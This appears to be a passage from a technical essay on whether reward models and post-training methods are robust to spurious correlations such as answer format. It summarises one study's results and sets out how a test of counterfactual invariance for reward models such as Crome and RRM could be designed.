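Crome's tests measure accuracy on different benchmarks, but they don't vary how strongly a particular spurious attribute correlates with the label in training. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) does vary this, setting the level of spurious correlation at 10% or 90%, but it tests policies rather than reward models. It compares supervised fine-tuning, which trains on good answers, with DPO and KTO, which learn from preferences, on synthetic tasks in mathematics, instruction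 following and answering questions about documents.

More spurious correlation often, but not always, reduced accuracy. DPO's average accuracy across three Llama models fell from 40.1% to 37.1% on one kind of instruction and rose from 11.9% to 13.3% on another. The preference-based methods were relatively robust in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex tasks with a lot of context. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every case.

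The study didn't test any reward models, including RRM and Crome. Its design would work for testing them, though, because the experimenters know which attribute is spurious and how strongly it correlates with preference in the training data.

### What a test of invariance would need

Counterfactual invariance concerns individual answers, so average effects are not enough to test it. Suppose switching from a paragraph to a list raises the scores of half the answers by one point and lowers the rest by one point. RATE would estimate the effect of format as zero, although the average size of the change, ignoring its sign, is one point. Some of that change may come from rewording, so the test also needs control rewrites that keep the same format. If those change scores by 0.9 points on average, again ignoring sign, format explains little of the change.

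The two versions must also be equally good. Mathematics is a convenient place to start because software can check the final answer, although people would still have to confirm that the explanation is as clear as before. Queries that specify a format need separate treatment, since a reward model should respond to format in those cases.

Small changes in score are not enough, because a reward model that gave every answer the same score would be perfectly invariant. The test should compare them with the changes caused by real errors. RewardBench 2 does something similar with its queries that have several correct answers. Crome scored 81.9% on them, RRM 79.9% and the plain model 77.9%, but with only 102 queries, two-point differences are weak evidence.

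To show that a training method produces invariance, researchers would correlate an attribute with the label at several strengths in the preference data, then reverse the correlation in the test data. If the reward model is invariant, the attribute should have the same small effect on its scores at every strength. Crome is supposed to work without a list of spurious attributes, so someone other than its developers should choose the attribute, and the oracle's instructions should not mention it. The researchers would then need to repeat the measurements on answers from a policy optimised against the reward model, where any remaining dependence on the attribute has the most effect.
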